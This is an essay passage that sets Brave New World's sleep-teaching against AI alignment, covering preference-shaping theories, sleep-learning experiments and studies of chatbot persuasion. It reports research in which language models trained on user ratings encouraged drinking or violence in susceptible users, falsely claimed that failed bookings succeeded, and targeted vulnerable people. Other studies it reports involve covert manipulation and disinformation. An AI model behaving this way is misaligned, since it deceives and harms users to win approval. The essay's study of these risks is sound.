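*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the basic target should be normative standards suited to an AI system's social role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than preferences. Everyone with a stake would negotiate those standards. Under the standards most people apply to teachers, a system in that role could teach a reluctant child to read but not whisper slogans to her at night. But roles depend on the society. In the World State, a Hatchery nurse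 who plays the recordings is doing her job well, and nearly all citizens would approve of her duties if consulted. The proposal therefore needs negotiators whose opinions the system has not already shaped.

In *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems will inevitably influence preferences, and that designers should therefore govern how preferences develop. Under their proposal, an AI system still tries to improve a person's well-being, but only through plans that respect five limits. Applying these limits to the Beta lesson gives mixed results.

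| Limit | Requirement | Does the Beta lesson pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values stays below a set level | Yes, since it prevents envy |
| Reflective endorsement | Judging by her final preferences, she would not want to revise what happened | Yes, since she is glad to be a Beta |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay within a set distance of a baseline and move no faster than a set rate | Depends on the baseline |
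| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences do not grow | No, if Alphas don't really work terribly hard |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | When her wants are unclear, the system keeps her options open | Probably not |

The lesson passes both tests that depend on the woman's own later state of mind. The limits that might rule it out require an outsider to judge what is true, which options matter, or what her childhood should be compared with. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as the baseline for educational systems. If the baseline were an ordinary nursery in the World State, the lesson would count as no influence. Kanwal and Tran leave the baselines and thresholds open and say that these choices are partly value judgements. They also concede that comparing a system's effects with what would happen without it is a poor test where people's existing preferences already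 reflect discrimination or addiction.

### The case for keeping preferences as the target

All these repairs give someone other than the user a say in which of her wants should count, so they are open to the objection of paternalism that Carroll and colleagues raise about Diana. She may have good reason to want to be left on the sofa, and a trainer that serves her "higher self" overrules what she wants now. Huxley's Controllers are also paternalists, since they decided what would be good for everyone and then taught people to agree.

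The same worry arises in practice. Companies usually train chatbots on the judgements of paid annotators who follow written guidelines. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, argue that those judgements may not reflect what ordinary users care about, and that users' own reactions are a better guide. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that sensitivity to preferences can at least keep a system from doing things nobody wants.

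A defender of preferences could therefore keep preference satisfaction as the goal but count only preferences that formed without the system's influence. This answers Plan B but doesn't address earlier conditioning. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* warns that people may want less because they have adapted to their situation and mistakenly believe they are entitled to no more. Even if a system never changed an adult Beta's preferences, satisfying them would help keep her in her caste.

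The charge of paternalism is strongest when the user is an adult who hears rival opinions and can switch the system off. It is much weaker in a nursery, because somebody is going to shape a small child's wants in any case.

### What language models learn from user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training produces this kind of influence in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training, on feedback from simulated users. Other language models played these users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down, trained the model to imitate the first group and avoid the second, and repeated the cycle. They used about 128,000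 opening situations, covering therapy-style chats, bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. In the therapy chats, the model learned to encourage drinking, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement. In the booking tasks, the booking tool always failed, and users tended to give poor ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the trained model began talking users out of their plans, with questions like "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" This was the behaviour in the experiment closest to the World State's method, because the model tried to stop users wanting a ticket it couldn't book.

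The model also learned whom to influence. When only 2% of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement, it picked them out from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. In another version the two groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. Asked to reason privately before answering, a model trained this way almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, much as Mond justifies the State. (Such reasoning may not reveal what really produced the answer.)

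Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, including the tool that always fails. They also distinguish what they found, which they call feedback gaming, from deeper, more lasting changes to a person's values. Their model mostly exploited weaknesses in how users give ratings. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce significantly more harm, so the experiment doesn't show a model discovering a slow investment like Plan B.

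In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later found similar trade-offs in other settings when they trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Deception and disinformation increased even when the models had instructions to stay truthful.

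Han and colleagues at Meta ran a test with real users of the company's chatbot, who can leave a heart on a reply and do so on about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained two versions of a model partly to earn hearts, one with a light weight on that goal and one with a heavy weight, and compared them with a version without that goal. Each version received at least a million live prompts. The light version raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the heavy one by 28%, while their helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. Both became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Because people often leave a heart at the end of a chat, the heavy version also began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. The test counted hearts, so it can't show whether users' preferences changed.

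## How far people's wants can be changed without their notice

One early attempt to influence people in their sleep closely copied the novel's dormitories. In late 1957 the Woodland Road Camp, a prison in Tulare County, California, put miniature loudspeakers under the pillows of volunteers and connected them to a phonograph in the warden's office. Every hour of the night the speakers whispered a short homily on moral living, sometimes in the first person, as if the prisoner himself were declaring his love for everyone. Huxley describes the trial in *Brave New World Revisited* but gives no results, so it shows only that officials were willing to try the method.

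### What Huxley had to go on

Huxley's main scientific source was a 1955 review by Charles Simon and William Emmons of ten studies of sleep-learning. All ten tested memory, usually by asking people in the morning what a recording had told them overnight, so none directly tested moral training. Simon and Emmons found weaknesses in every study's design, statistics or method of deciding who was asleep. Some learning did seem to happen, but in a peculiar waking state that people later forgot being in, so Simon and Emmons refused to call it sleep-learning.

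Huxley told his readers that "hypnopaedia actually works", about as well as hypnosis. He relied on an article by Theodore Barber, who had found that people in light sleep accept suggestions as readily as people in a hypnotic trance. Many sleepers who were told they would wake up thirsty did. Huxley had also seen what he considered remarkable results in small children whose mothers whispered suggestions to them at night to cure bed-wetting or nail-biting.

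Huxley's other evidence was weak. He cited grateful customers of companies that sold bedtime records, including a slimming record with the line "I am cold to chocolate, insensible to the lure of potatoes". A manufacturer told him that about 20% of buyers reported striking results quickly, while 8% asked for their money back. But people who buy such a record already want to change, and nobody had compared them with people who slept beside a silent phonograph.

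Huxley and the reviewers may have disagreed more about what counts as sleep than about the facts. Barber identified light sleep by alpha waves, a brain rhythm that also occurs in people who are awake, so some of his sleepers may have been in the state that Simon and Emmons excluded. The distinction would hardly matter to a Controller, because a drowsy child who can't question the lesson or remember hearing it would serve his purpose as well as a sleeping one.

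### Modern experiments on sleepers

Sleep-learning then came to look like a myth. In their own experiments, Simon and Emmons used brain activity to check that people were asleep, and found that the sleepers couldn't recall what they had heard. Cellini and Parma (2015), in a commentary on *Olfactory aversive conditioning during sleep reduces cigarette-smoking behavior*, credit a 2012 experiment by Arzi and colleagues with reopening the question. Arzi's team played tones to sleeping people along with pleasant or foul odours. The sleepers came to sniff more strongly at the tones that had accompanied pleasant odours, even without an odour, and they still did so after waking.

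In the paper that Cellini and Parma discuss, Arzi, Holtzman and colleagues (2014) used this kind of learning on 66 smokers who wanted to quit. In one session, they paired the smell of cigarettes with very unpleasant odours. The smokers kept diaries for a week before and a week after. Those who received the pairing in stage 2 sleep, a fairly light stage, cut their smoking by 34.4% on average, compared with 11.9% for those who received it in rapid eye movement sleep. Individual results varied widely. The same treatment had no significant effect on people who were awake, and unpaired smells reduced sleepers' smoking less than paired ones. The Jerusalem Post's *Look to Pavlov if you want to cut cigarettes* reports that the sleepers didn't remember smelling anything.

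This conditioning of smokers is closer to what the nurses do to Delta babies with roses and electric shocks than to the whisper in the Beta dormitory, because it creates an aversion without words. The smokers also already wanted to quit. Cellini and Parma doubt that anyone can predict the result in people without that wish, and they specifically mention young children. The reduction in smoking lasted several days, and they would like to see volunteers followed for six to twelve months. *Exposure to Olfactory Alcohol Cues During Non-rapid Eye Movement Sleep* reports on a related approach, in which the smell of alcohol during sleep did not reduce craving in patients with alcohol dependence.

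Words played during sleep can also change people's preferences, at least for snacks. In *Promoting subjective preferences in simple economic choices during nap* (Ai, Yin and colleagues, 2018), 92 adults bid for sixty familiar snacks. About half of them then took a nap, not knowing that they would hear anything, while a loudspeaker played the names of eight of the snacks ten times each. Afterwards, their bids for the named snacks rose by 8.3% more than their bids for the others. When offered a named snack and another they had valued equally, they chose the named one 59.4% of the time. People who heard the names while awake chose it 52.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The researchers excluded two people who could recall the sounds, and took their final measurements the same day.

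The World State could use this effect to sell more snacks. But the participants already knew the snacks, and Ai and colleagues think the names may have revived memories of eating them or drawn attention to them later. In either case, the nap strengthened an existing liking.

A better-known experiment by Hu and colleagues (2015), described in Humiston and Wamsley's *Unlearning implicit social biases during sleep* (2019), tried to reduce prejudice. Forty people practised pairing women's faces with scientific words and Black faces with positive words, with a different sound for each pairing. While they napped, the researchers replayed one of the two sounds. Judging by how quickly people sorted words and faces, the bias linked to that sound then fell, while the other stayed the same. A week later, the difference between the two biases was no longer significant.

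Humiston and Wamsley repeated the procedure with 31 students, enough for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. They found no effect, either straight after the nap or a week later. The waking practice appeared to do more, since the average bias score fell from 0.56 to 0.26 before anyone slept. One failed replication doesn't settle the matter, but Beitner and Feld (2026), in *Reactivating memory, replicating science*, note that the effects of replaying sounds to strengthen memories may be considerably smaller than early reports implied. Their project, ManyBeds, is retesting the technique with more than 13 laboratories and a planned 600 participants, and was still collecting data in March 2026.

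*Updating social evaluation during sleep* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest modern equivalent of the Beta lesson. Participants studied photographs of two women, Wang Fang and Chen Min, and learned five good and five bad traits for each. During deep sleep, they heard one woman's name paired with sixteen new compliments, such as "sincere" and "reliable", ten times each. The full set would take about eleven minutes. After waking, participants rated the praised woman 4.21 for likeability and the other 3.61. When they had to pick one of the two to divide some money, 77.8% picked the praised woman. No one remembered any of the compliments, and the researchers excluded four people who had heard sounds. The analysis covered 106 people, including a control group that heard only a name. The control group did not picture that woman's face as more attractive.

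Zhao and colleagues can't rule out that the recording merely strengthened good traits that people had learned before the nap. They also did no follow-up, so the liking may have disappeared by the next day. They still warn that propagandists or advertisers could exploit the method.

None of these experiments shows a sleeper acquiring a new value, such as a preference for one way of life over another. Arzi and colleagues created a new association, but it helped people do what they already wanted. Zhao and colleagues may have created a new attitude towards a stranger in a photograph. Both studies, however, tested adults in a single session. The Director prescribes thirty months and starts with children, whom Huxley thought more suggestible, so one could fairly object that nobody has tested the novel's method.

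### Persuasion by chatbots

Researchers have changed waking people's opinions on a much larger scale. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, each instructed to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with people who had no conversation, participants were 9.4 points closer to the model's position on a 100-point scale of agreement. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, people retained 36% to 42% of the initial effect.

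The most advanced models in the experiment were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and stronger ones now exist. Greater size alone may not make models much more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that using ten times as much computing power in the main training run would make a model 1.6 points more persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI is already more persuasive than expert humans in written conversation.

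Much of the persuasion came from factual claims. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral outlook did worse than the plain instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Across all the conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. Many of the claims were false, though. When the newer GPT-4o concentrated on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people, because telling a Llama model to make facts up didn't make it more persuasive.

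Someone arguing about politics with a chatbot will almost certainly notice its arguments, though she may underestimate their effect, but she is less likely to notice a hidden aim. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro secret goals in conversations about public policy, investments and food supplements. Their 10,101 participants lived in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to a model that was also told to manipulate them, some talked to a model given only the secret goal, and the rest read cards that favoured one side.

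On investments, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did, and people who talked to either version were also more likely to stake bonus money on their choice. On supplements, only the version instructed to manipulate won over more opponents than the cards did. The measurements were taken right after the conversations, so they don't show how long the effects lasted.

In the policy conversations, the model instructed to manipulate used a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to guilt or false urgency, in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the model without those instructions. Surprisingly, the two were about equally persuasive. Participants who encountered appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to be persuaded.

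*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) looked at covert steering in everyday advice. People's beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points after they talked to GPT-4o, and by 15.8 points among 115 people who talked to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These figures count movement in either direction, and the experiment included conversations without manipulation, so the averages don't measure how far people moved towards the hidden goal.

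### Changed beliefs and changed wants

Most of these results concern beliefs, or wants that depend on beliefs. Someone who comes to support a rent freeze because of a chatbot's claim that it will reduce homelessness has a new policy preference, but she already wanted less homelessness. In Heathwood's terms, her basic desires are the same. The supplement experiment did measure a preference between two products, but participants choosing a sleep aid presumably wanted to sleep well before they used Gemini. The Beta lesson shapes more basic attitudes, because it teaches a child whom to despise and which life to be glad of.

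A chatbot may affect wants more directly when it isn't arguing for anything. In experiments between January and April 2026, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, which validated whatever users said, with a neutral version. Over time, the sycophantic version made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. Someone who feels that way will probably come to want less company, though that feeling isn't yet a settled preference for avoiding people. The Beta child, by contrast, has learned not to want to play with Deltas from a script written for that purpose.

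### How chatbots compare with sleep-teaching

| Feature | Sleep-teaching in the novel | Chatbots in the persuasion experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 46,800 times for the Beta class lesson | Usually one short conversation |
| Lowered resistance | The listener is asleep | The listener is awake and can argue |
| Captive audience | Children can't leave the dormitory | Paid volunteers can stop |
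| Single source | The State locks away rival books and abolishes parents | One chatbot speaks for a few minutes, and rivals are available afterwards |
| Absence of reasons | Slogans that nobody can question | Many factual claims, some of them false |

The last row shows the sharpest difference, since chatbots persuade best when they offer evidence. A person can look up a chatbot's claim, even a false one, but not "I'm really awfully glad I'm a Beta". The contrast weakens as the number of claims grows. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model combining all the most persuasive features they tested would move people by 15.9 points. In those conditions the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and almost 30% were inaccurate. Few people would check 22 claims, so many would accept them much as the sleeping child accepts that Alphas work terribly hard.

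The experiments also kept participants partly captive. In the policy study, Akbulut and colleagues stopped participants from leaving the browser window so that they couldn't discover that the charities asking for donations didn't exist. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sit through a long political argument with an AI system without being paid. An AI companion that someone chose to talk to every evening might come closer to the conditions in the novel's dormitory, because it could provide repetition, and perhaps a single trusted source, without compulsion. A single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot can't show how strong that influence would be.

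### The European Union's ban

Akbulut and colleagues explain that Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act prohibits AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only when these practices "cause or are likely to cause" significant harm.

The ban probably wouldn't cover the Hatchery's recordings, because a phonograph isn't an AI system. If an AI system chose what to whisper to each sleeping child, the whispering could plausibly count as a subliminal technique, and small children are plainly vulnerable. But the ban also requires harm, which would be difficult to show. A girl taught this way grows up healthy, likes her work and has no complaint. If harm means distress or frustrated wants, the ban doesn't cover her case. Garnett would say that her subjection to the State's will is itself a harm, but a regulator would have to convince a court of that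 against her own testimony. It might be easier to point to something she had lost, such as work she could have done and now refuses to consider.

Akbulut and colleagues use a broader test in their own research. They treat manipulation as a harm in itself, because it undermines a person's ability to decide, and count its effects separately. A law based on this test would protect the contented Beta. It would also cover manipulation that does people good, unless it included an exception, which Mond would try to claim.
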